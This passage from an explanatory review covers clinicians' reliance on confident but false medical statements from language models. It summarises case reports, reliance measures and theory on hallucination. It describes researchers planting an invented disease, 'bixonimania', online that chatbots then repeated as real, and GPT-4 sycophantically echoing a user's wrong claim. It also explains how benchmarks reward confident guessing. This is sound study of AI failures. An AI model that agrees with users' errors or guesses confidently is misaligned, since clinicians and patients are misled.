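# Clinician reliance on confident but incorrect medical statements from language models

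## The problem and the terms needed to describe it

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists now ask clinical questions of language models, which are computer systems trained to predict text so that they can answer questions and write documents. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues (2026), in the journal *JAMA*, counted about 271 million questions that US clinicians sent to one AI platform in two and a half years. Many of the answers that language models give are right, but others are wrong and sound just as confident. Clinicians have to tell them apart, often in a hurry and often outside their own specialty.

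In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor on a night shift asks a chatbot for the dose of a blood-thinning drug. The patient's kidneys are failing, so the drug will leave the body slowly and the safe dose is about half the usual one. The doctor mentions the kidneys, but the chatbot replies in two tidy sentences with the usual dose. The doctor either prescribes it or spends three minutes checking the hospital's drug reference and finds the lower dose.

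The case has five steps: the question, the false output, the doctor's acceptance of it, the action (a prescription) and the harm (a bleed). Any of them might not have happened. The doctor might have used the drug reference instead of asking the model. The model might have given the right dose, or a wrong one with a warning to check it. The doctor might have thought the dose looked high. A pharmacist might have stopped the order, and even if nobody did, the patient might have taken several doses without bleeding. Researchers therefore can't assume that a rate they measure at one step applies to the next. For example, if a model gives a wrong dose in 5% of its answers, it doesn't follow that 5% of patients are injured.

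### The tools

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers at different times. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and many then train it further on human ratings of its answers, as Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) explain in *Black Box Warning*, a paper for infectious disease specialists. The basic procedure does not include looking up facts such as a drug's dose, which is one cause of the errors described below.

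Clinicians encounter these models in three forms, the most familiar being the general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, which takes questions on any subject. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, also offers verified US clinicians a free version, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, with clinical search and citations. On its help page for this version, OpenAI leaves responsibility for every care decision with the clinician and advises independent verification "as appropriate".

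Literature-answering services, of which OpenEvidence is the best known, cover only medicine. They depend on retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model, which can then use and cite them in its answer. OpenEvidence has licensing deals with publishers including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it attaches a list of linked references to each answer. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, put the same question about cervical screening to its in-depth mode twice, four weeks apart. The first report cited 13 references and the second 23. UpToDate, an older reference work whose articles have named authors, offered one article with 74 references. A fixed article can also be wrong, but every reader sees the same mistake and somebody can correct it. Links don't guarantee that the sources support an answer, because a citation can be genuine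 but irrelevant to the claim, a problem that Heydari and Alavi (2026) describe in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*.

The remaining tools are built into the patient record. They draft notes from the audio of consultations, summarise long histories, or draft replies to patients' messages. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's new role as an "AI reviewer" and the "final filter". With these tools, a clinician can be given a false statement without asking a question, in a document they are about to sign. Once the statement is in the record, the next clinician may read it as fact.

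### The errors

Output that is false or that no source supports, but that reads as if it were true, is usually called "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories without intent to deceive, because a model perceives nothing. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, propose "AI misinformation" because they think "hallucination" stigmatises people who do hallucinate. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *Scientific American*'s *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, argue for "bullshit" because, they say, the system is indifferent to truth even when its output happens to be true.

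Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations, and this matters more than their disagreement over the label. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts any misleading medical content. Other researchers count only contradictions of established fact, or only departures from the document the model was given. A correct dose for the wrong patient is a hallucination under the first definition but arguably not under the others. Heydari and Alavi found no agreed definition, so two published hallucination rates may measure different things.

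Sorting errors by what it takes to catch them is more useful to a clinician. Invented facts and references are the easiest to catch, at least for someone who checks. Kim and colleagues give the examples of "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist, and a large trial that never took place. They also reproduce a transcript in which speech-recognition software wrote that a patient took "hyperactivated antibiotics", which the patient never said. A search is enough to show that the drug and the trial are invented, but only the recording or the patient can reveal the error in the transcript.

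A quick literature search can miss an error in which a true fact is applied to the wrong patient. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model recommended tetracycline for a woman with suspected Lyme disease who was 28 weeks pregnant. Tetracyclines do treat Lyme disease, so a search would seem to confirm the advice, but amoxicillin is the safe choice in pregnancy. Amoxicillin would be the wrong choice for a patient with a penicillin allergy. The blood thinner error in the invented case is of the same kind, since the full dose is correct for most people.

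A language model's advice can also omit something important. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a patient with a *Candida* yeast infection in the blood, where the advice leaves out the need to remove a central venous catheter, a tube in a large vein. Even if every sentence in the advice is accurate, the clinician has to remember the missing step.

Overconfidence can accompany any of these. It means stating or implying a higher chance of being right than the system's record justifies. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 90% confidence, nine in ten are right. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time but sounds certain every time is accurate but overconfident, and its tone doesn't help the clinician find the 5% of answers that are wrong.

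Schwartz and colleagues showed how the errors combine when they asked GPT-3.5, a long-superseded OpenAI model, for a plan to treat HIV-related cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. Most of the plan was sound, including the choice of antifungal drugs. But it recommended starting HIV treatment within two weeks, although a randomised trial had found more deaths with early treatment than with a delay of five weeks or more. It also relied on drugs to lower the pressure in the skull, where guidelines call for draining fluid. The prose was equally fluent throughout. When the researchers pasted the plan into the newer GPT-4 as a check, GPT-4 called it "comprehensive and well-informed". When asked for references, it cited a World Health Organization guideline that recommends against early treatment.

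GPT-4 gave the right finding only after the researchers cited the trial, and it then repeated the wrong date they had given. This is a small instance of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want. A clinician who checks a claim by asking the model "is this right?" may therefore get their own assumption back.

### Reliance and how to measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs. Psychologists first described it in aviation. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice (prescribing the full dose of blood thinner), and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not mention it (leaving the catheter in). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats it as plausible that fluent prose makes the bias worse,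 but found no study that had tested this directly. AHRQ adds a related hazard, complacency. People monitor reliable systems poorly, so a tool that seldom errs may leave its users less ready for its errors.

Clinicians who refuse to use language models lose the benefit of their good advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment with an older technology, software that alerts prescribers to mistakes. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a problem, participants missed 28.7% more errors than those without it.

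The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Reliance is a behaviour and so differs from trust, which is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who might distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option.

Their way of measuring it requires each person to decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the advice. Without the first decision, nobody can tell whether a clinician followed the model or already agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues then set aside the cases in which the first decision and the advice were the same, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

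$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the clinician then changed to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the clinician was first wrong and the model right}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the clinician then kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the clinician was first right and the model wrong}}$$

The following figures are made up. A clinician makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about whether a drug is safe for a particular patient, first alone and then with a model's advice.

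| Clinician's first answer | Model's advice | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 | 21 |

Relative AI reliance is 20 out of 25, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The tool helped overall, since the clinician was right 65 times alone and 79 times with advice. But the clinician relied on it too much for six patients, changing a correct decision to a wrong one, and too little for five others, keeping a wrong decision when the advice was correct.

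The clinician made 79 right decisions. Accepting every piece of advice would have given 80, with a relative self-reliance of zero, and ignoring all of it would have given 65. Accepting all the good advice and rejecting all the bad would have given 90. For reliance to be appropriate, Schemmer and colleagues require the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. The clinician did not meet that standard, since the AI alone would have made 80 right decisions.

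Not all studies count over-reliance this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used an older definition, under which any acceptance of wrong advice is over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. With the made-up figures, the older definition gives a rate of 16 out of 20 (80%), compared with 6 out of 10 (60%) under the narrower one. They also found that 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or online crowd workers, so most findings from this method are about people without medical training.

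The two ratios don't always improve together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 online participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from about 30% to 39% and left relative self-reliance near 70%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only highlighted features, but kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. If a safeguard is evaluated on only one of the ratios, an improvement may just mean that users accepted more advice, or rejected more, regardless of whether it was correct.

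Neither ratio includes the severity of a mistake, and one fatal overdose may outweigh many small improvements. Both also leave out the time spent checking. A doctor who looks up every answer in the drug reference is well protected but has saved no time, and hospitals often buy the tool to save time.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the literature is argument, and only five of the 21 sources in Heydari and Alavi's review were empirical. The empirical studies differ roughly by which steps between question and harm they examine. Case reports can trace an error from question to harm, which proves that it happens, but they give no rate because nobody counts the occasions on which a clinician caught the error or never knew of it. Tests of the models measure false output. They commonly use vignettes, which are written descriptions of real or invented patients, and can compare many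 models on identical questions. They do not show whether a clinician would have believed the answer.

Trials that give physicians wrong advice measure acceptance, and randomisation lets researchers attribute the change in decisions to the advice. But the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong, and they usually have to make it wrong far more often than a good model would. In the made-up table, relative self-reliance rested on just ten decisions, and a better model would leave even fewer. The resulting percentages describe how people respond to errors they encounter, not the share of patients at risk in an ordinary clinic. Experiments on error detection by clinicians and on safeguards have the same limit.

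Surveys reach large numbers of working clinicians but can record only the errors those clinicians noticed. Observation of tools in daily use comes closest to real care, but a log of questions, like the one behind the *JAMA* figures, does not show whether the answers were correct. Legal sources deal with what happens after harm has occurred. The usual test of negligence is the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same situation. Experiments with mock jurors can show how lay people apply that test when a clinician followed or overruled a machine's advice.

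## Reported cases in which clinicians acted on false output

Very few publicly confirmed cases exist in which a clinician accepted a false statement from a language model and a patient was harmed. The best-documented clinical incident, from a London general practice, led to a needless appointment letter. In the other well-known examples, researchers found the false output in tests or professionals let it into a published paper. Nobody has reported an effect on a patient in those examples.

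A harmful error leaves a patient worse off. In a near miss, someone catches the error or chance prevents the harm. Much of what people call AI medical error is neither, because no patient's care depended on the output.

| Case | False output | Who let it through | Known effect on a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| London general practice, 2025 | Diabetes and probable angina in a healthy man's record | A staff member who checked summaries | A mistaken screening invitation; no treatment reported |
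| Whisper transcripts, 2024 | Words nobody had spoken, including the name of a nonexistent drug | Nobody known; researchers found the examples | None reported |
| Google's Med-Gemini paper, 2024 | A stroke in a part of the brain that does not exist | The paper's authors | None reported |
| Bixonimania, 2024 | An invented eyelid disease | Authors and reviewers of a dermatology paper | None reported |
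| Suspected fabricated references, reported in 2026 | Citations of papers that do not exist | Authors, reviewers and editors | None reported |

### A false diagnosis in a London patient's record

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-20s who had never had diabetes received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, the yearly check that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) offers to people with diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reconstructed the case from the man's records and from interviews. The man had a blood test booked for the next day, and the nurse there questioned the diagnosis. They looked through his notes and found AI-generated summaries. He then requested his full record and traced the diagnosis to an entry labelled "generated by Annie AI".

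Annie, made by Anima Health, processes documents that arrive at a practice, such as hospital letters, and suggests a summary and diagnostic codes, which a person must review before filing. The false entry appeared around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but did not mention it. The entry falsely listed chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes late the previous year, and several medicines with their doses. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, "Health City".

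Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that a medical summariser at the practice (the person who condenses incoming letters for the record, usually an administrator) had spotted the mistake in the summary and started to correct it, then got distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

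Which of them is right depends on how often Annie makes errors this serious, and neither gave a figure. In a hypothetical practice that files 1,000 summaries a month, if 20 contained a serious falsehood and reviewers caught 95% of those, one patient a month would still end up with a false entry. If only one summary in 10,000 were that bad, a reviewer's lapse would very rarely coincide with one.

This case is evidence that human review can fail even after the reviewer has found the error. It is not automation bias, because the summariser did not believe the false summary.

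Nolan presumes that the false entry triggered the screening invitation, which seems likely but is unconfirmed. The man is not reported to have received treatment for diabetes or angina, and the nurse's question came early enough to make this close to a near miss. His age probably made the error easier to catch, because diabetes and heart disease look odd in the notes of a healthy man in his 20s. He also knew his own history. The same entry would have looked ordinary in the notes of a 75-year-old who takes eight medicines, and a doctor might have adjusted a prescription because of it or, in an emergency, assumed that new chest pain was known angina.

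The basic facts are fairly well supported, since Nolan's magazine, *Fortune*, reviewed the records and the NHS confirmed the error. The cause is much less clear, and Anima Health did not answer *Fortune*'s questions. The address looks like placeholder text from a sample document, so a software fault seems more likely than a misreading of the tonsillitis letter, though this is a guess.

### Errors found in tests and publications

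The "hyperactivated antibiotics" that Kim and colleagues reproduce came from Whisper, an OpenAI model that turns speech into text. Academic researchers found the imaginary drug when they ran Whisper on recordings from a research archive. Their work shows that the software can invent a drug, but not whether a clinician has ever signed a note containing one. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians had started using a note-writing tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. The tool deleted the original audio, so clinicians could not check a note against it.

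A 2024 Google paper on Med-Gemini, a family of medical models, included an example brain scan report in which the model identified an old stroke in the "basilar ganglia", a structure that does not exist. The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem. The paper's many authors missed the mistake, which became widely known only in August 2025, when *The Verge* reported that the neurologist Bryan Moore had spotted it. Google described it as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data.

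Most doctors would correctly guess that the model's phrase should have been "basal ganglia." The authors may have missed the error because a reader who knows the right term can correct it without noticing. A reader who took the phrase to mean the basilar artery would think of a different and often more dangerous stroke. No patient's treatment is known to have depended on the report.

ECRI, a US non-profit organisation that tests medical devices and investigates accidents, ranks the ten worst health technology hazards each year. In *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, ECRI ranks chatbot misuse first for 2026, ahead of sudden loss of access to electronic records and falsified medical products. ECRI's experts say that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests, promoted poor-quality supplies and made up body parts.

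ECRI describes only one example in detail. It concerns electrosurgery, in which a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current. The current leaves the body through a return electrode, a large pad on the patient's skin. Over a bony area the pad may make poor contact, which concentrates the current in a small patch of skin and can burn it. In a test that involved no patient, ECRI asked a chatbot whether the pad could go over the shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly replied that it could.

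ECRI chooses its hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device testing. Its announcement describes no case in which a clinician injured a patient by following a chatbot, so the ranking is better read as expert judgement about where harm is likely than as a count of injuries. It also covers fewer tools than the headline implies. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, explains in *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* that ECRI deliberately tested only common general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and left out products designed for health, including OpenEvidence.

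False output has reached the medical literature on a much larger scale through reference lists. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) follows an earlier audit in which the same researchers checked the open-access papers in PubMed Central, a large public archive of biomedical research, and flagged thousands of references as suspected fabrications. Typically, the title and author names were plausible, but the identifier led to an unrelated paper. In one article, on operations that reroute urine after the bladder is removed or bypassed, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

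An author might paste in one wrong identifier by accident, but is unlikely to do so 18 times in a list of 30. Language models are the likely cause. The same researchers cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. They also point out that an audit of published papers cannot show which model invented a reference. Any harm to patients is likely to be indirect. A surgeon who wants to know how often an operation leads to infection may find a figure in the article and then discover that its source does not exist, but most readers won't check the source.

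### Bixonimania, a disease invented as a test

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, set out to follow one false claim from its first publication. Osmanovic Thunström had the idea while teaching students where language models get their training data, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws partly on an investigation in *Nature*. The research team made up a condition called bixonimania, whose symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids, and blamed it on blue light from screens.

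The team began planting the disease online in March 2024 with a post on the blogging site Medium. It followed with two scientific-looking reports, on 26 April and 6 May, on a preprint server, where researchers share papers before other experts have reviewed them. The name of the reports' lead author, "Lazljiv Izgubljenovic", roughly means "lying loser".

The second report, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial in which people sat under a blue lamp for up to 12 hours a day for four weeks. Pigmentation around their eyes supposedly rose by 15%, compared with less than 2% in the control group. A careful reader could have seen that the trial was invented. The methods section refers to "fifty made-up individuals" and "the very made-up participants". The listed funder is the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery", named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

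Dermatologists could also have caught two mistakes from the abstract alone. It described light with wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres as "blue", although that range runs from green to red. It also reported the strongest effect in people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", but the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its reaction to sunlight, has only six types, numbered I to VI.

Chatbots soon described bixonimania as a real disease. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name. Others had asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light, and the answers they received are more worrying because they had not supplied the false idea themselves.

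The fake trial appeared only in May, so the April answers must have drawn on the blog posts or the first preprint. Developers usually finish training a model months before releasing it, so at least Copilot, which searches the web, more likely found the planted pages and paraphrased them than learned the claims in training. Some definitions of hallucination would exclude the bixonimania answers, because they were false but followed a source.

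The chatbots' users got a fluent sentence or two with the jokes removed, whereas someone who found the same pages through a search engine would have seen the document itself, with Sideshow Bob and the made-up participants in it. This difference is a reason to doubt the objection that the experiment proves only that the internet contains nonsense.

The last step, from chatbots to the professional literature, is partly established. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a teaching hospital in India. In a passage on screen time, the three authors, who were from a dermatology department, wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". POM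 stands for periorbital melanosis, the medical name for dark circles. They cited the fake trial for this claim, and neither they nor the peer reviewers caught that the disease was made up.

It is unknown whether a chatbot played any part in the citation, and the paper doesn't mention AI. The authors may have asked a chatbot about blue light and dark circles, but they could just as easily have found the fake trial through an ordinary search, since its title contains "blue light" and "periorbital hyperpigmentation". Their sentence also says that research into the mechanism is under way, which resembles the closing line of the fake abstract. They could have taken this from a quick reading of the abstract or from a chatbot's summary. The case shows that specialists cited a source they can't have read carefully, but not how they found it.

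The sentence also seems not to have affected care. Banchhor and colleagues sorted their patients into four established types of dark circles and diagnosed nobody with bixonimania.

The correction took 16 months. *Cureus* retracted the paper at the end of March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. The retraction notice, quoted in Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, cites the "presence of three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". According to Tangermann, ChatGPT was still giving inconsistent answers that spring. It described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably a made-up or fringe label, and a few days later described it as real.

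### Patients who used chatbots alone

The clearest published injury involves a patient who acted without a clinician. In a case that US doctors reported in 2025, a 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He used it for three months and came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and he spent weeks in hospital. The doctors could not see his conversation with the chatbot, but when they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, its answer included bromide as a substitute for chloride. Cases like this are poor evidence about clinicians. A doctor or pharmacist would probably have known that bromide is toxic, and in a hospital a second person often checks an order before a patient receives anything. But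 a clinician who does accept a false answer can prescribe drugs that a patient cannot buy, and can repeat the mistake with many patients. The error may also be harder to trace. The poisoned man's doctors had good reason to ask what he had been taking and why, but when a clinician's own prescription causes the illness, an investigation may identify the drug without establishing why the clinician prescribed it.

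### Why so few cases are on record

The small number of confirmed cases could mean that clinicians catch nearly all the errors, or that nobody records the ones they miss. The best evidence comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national system of hospitals and clinics for veterans. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog, reviewed how VA staff use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave a first warning in January, and VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) presented the full findings in June.

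The VA shares an incident-reporting system with the Department of Defense that receives about 180,000 reports a year of medical errors and near misses. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

That result is not reassuring, because staff evidently used the tools for patients often. On an internal site where staff shared prompts (the instructions a user gives a chatbot), 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising patients' histories. One of the VA's online forums about the tools had almost 11,000 active users in 90 days. The VA had no means of measuring how many patients' notes the tools helped to write.

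The inspectors said the search found nothing partly because staff who report an incident choose its cause from a list that did not include AI. The VA's patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added, but no formal decision followed. A safety manager would therefore file an AI-related incident under another heading, perhaps according to what happened to the patient. "It's very tricky," the centre's AI lead told the inspectors. "We don't have the best answer yet."

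The VA had no way to identify notes that the chat tools had drafted. If a patient had a bad reaction to a drug and investigators found a false statement in the notes, they could not have told whether a doctor or a chatbot had written it. The man in London could trace his false diagnosis only because the entry was labeled with the software's name.

VA leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed individual users' responsibility. VA OIG rejected the comparison because the tools produce new text, such as a draft note from a visit transcript, instead of finding links. The VA already required testing before use and continuing monitoring for its AI scribe, which drafts notes from consultations, but not for the chat tools, which staff were using for much the same purpose.

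Outside the VA, too, there may be no duty to report. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but ECRI notes that general chatbots are not regulated as medical devices. In their guidance, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI ask for voluntary reporting of AI-related safety events. Even a willing reporter may not know that AI was involved. ECRI's *AI Resources* include a guide to reporting problems with AI-enabled devices, which covers how to tell whether a device uses AI.

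Clinicians can also have reasons not to report errors. In 2025 NHS England warned practices and hospitals about unapproved AI software, and the health secretary at the time, Wes Streeting, said he had heard "anecdotally down the pub" that some clinicians were recording notes with AI before their employers had approved it. A doctor who did this could not report an error by the software without admitting to breaking a rule.

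Above all, the errors look like ordinary mistakes. If the doctor in the first section's hypothetical case prescribes the full dose of blood thinner and the patient bleeds, the incident form will probably record a prescribing error in a patient with kidney failure, a mistake doctors made long before chatbots existed. The error could be hard to trace to the chatbot, since the conversation may be in the doctor's personal account and asking the same question again may produce the right dose. The NHS described even the London incident as human error, despite the labelled entry and the impossible hospital.

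Reported cases probably give a distorted picture of which errors occur. Absurd errors, such as a hospital in "Health City" or a stroke in the "basilar ganglia", attract attention. A correct drug at the wrong dose, or a plan that omits a necessary step, is more dangerous and much harder to trace to a language model.

The VA has agreed to make changes, with a target date of April 2027. Its patient safety centre plans to add an AI category to a forthcoming version of the reporting system, check whether AI contributed to the serious incidents it investigates, and teach staff to recognise and report incidents involving AI. The new category will still depend on someone realising that a chatbot contributed to the error, and a nurse or pharmacist who sees only the finished note may be unable to tell.

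## Why language models state false medical claims with confidence

Language models sometimes repeat errors from their sources, as with the "basilar ganglia" and bixonimania. They also produce falsehoods that appear nowhere in their training text. For example, the list of 18 nonexistent papers on urinary surgery is unlikely to have been copied from a published source. Such falsehoods result partly from how developers train, grade and tune the models, and partly from what happens when a model answers a question.

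### Training on text

Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this step alone leads to errors, even if every sentence in the text is true. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

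The argument depends on the difference between facts that follow a pattern and facts that don't. Drugs whose names end in "-pril" lower blood pressure in the same way, so a model trained on text about several of them can be right about another. No pattern gives exactly how much one obscure drug raises the blood level of another. If the training text never mentions the figure, the true one looks no more plausible than dozens of false ones. The model could avoid error by answering "I don't know", but training at this stage favours output that resembles the training text, and people who write about drug interactions usually give a figure.

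To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, all of it true, and half are random plausible falsehoods. A statement passes as valid if the model assigns it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible falsehoods. With $|V|$ as the number of valid statements, they prove that

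$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in recognising} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

A model writes statements in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, so it will sometimes write each falsehood that passes the test. The factor of 2 is there because falsehoods make up only half the statements in the test. The term $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. It measures how well calibrated the model's internal probabilities are, and these can differ from the confidence its wording conveys. Training keeps $\delta$ small because, as long as a gap remains, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

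For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a floor from the singleton rate, $sr$. This is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; sr \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and the formula uses the question with the fewest.

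The singleton rate, which is the share of facts that the training text mentions only once, indicates how often a question will concern a fact that the text never mentions. The reasoning comes from an estimate devised by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a survey belong to species that the surveyors saw only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next bird will belong to a species they haven't seen.

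In a made-up example, a model's training text contains a million statements of how much one drug raises the level of another. Each question has one right answer and 100 wrong ones, 20% of the statements are the only mention of their drug pair, and $\delta$ is zero. The floor on the error rate is then 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.118, or about 6%. With 100 million statements, it rises to about 16% because the third term shrinks. In their own illustration, Kalai and colleagues leave out the smaller terms and say that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

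The assumptions are strict. The training text contains no errors, and users ask questions in the same proportions as the text does. Each question has one right answer, which can be written only one way and can't be predicted from anything else. Real drug interactions are more predictable than this, because two drugs that the same liver enzyme breaks down will often interact, and a model can learn that pattern. An unexpected reaction that appears in a single case report fits the assumption better. Clinicians probably also ask about rare facts more often than the text does, because they already know the common ones, and this would push the error rate above the floor.

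The bound is uninformative for yes-or-no questions such as "do these drugs interact?", because with only one wrong answer the second term equals 2 and the floor falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem for those questions. The bound is also uninformative for facts that the training text repeats often. Warnings against tetracycline in pregnancy appear in any pharmacology textbook, so rarity can't explain why a model recommended it to a pregnant woman.

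Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not easily explain invented references. Authors and journals publicise papers, so most titles appear many times in the training data, and the singleton rate should be low. They suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. They also report that follow-up experiments by others largely confirm the relationship between the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination.

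Researchers disagree about whether such errors are inevitable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out a proof that any computable model will hallucinate on infinitely many questions, by constructing a set of correct answers that differs from the model's output on each of them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

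Most of this disagreement is about definitions. In the proof, every question has a single correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever an answer exists, though few clinicians would call it one. The proof also does not show which questions a given model will get wrong, or whether anyone would ask them in a clinic.

### Scores that reward guessing

The floor applies only to a model trained solely to predict text. Developers then train the model further, partly to remove errors, so something else must explain why confident errors survive. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers out of ten, and its instructions seem to give an unhelpful "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some factual errors a 5 or 6.

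When a right answer earns one point and anything else, including abstaining, earns none, an answer with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Results from two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues tested both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns give each model's score per 100 questions under different scoring rules.

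| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess every time, its right answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong ones to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so the model had missed few right answers by not guessing.

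The remedy they propose is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

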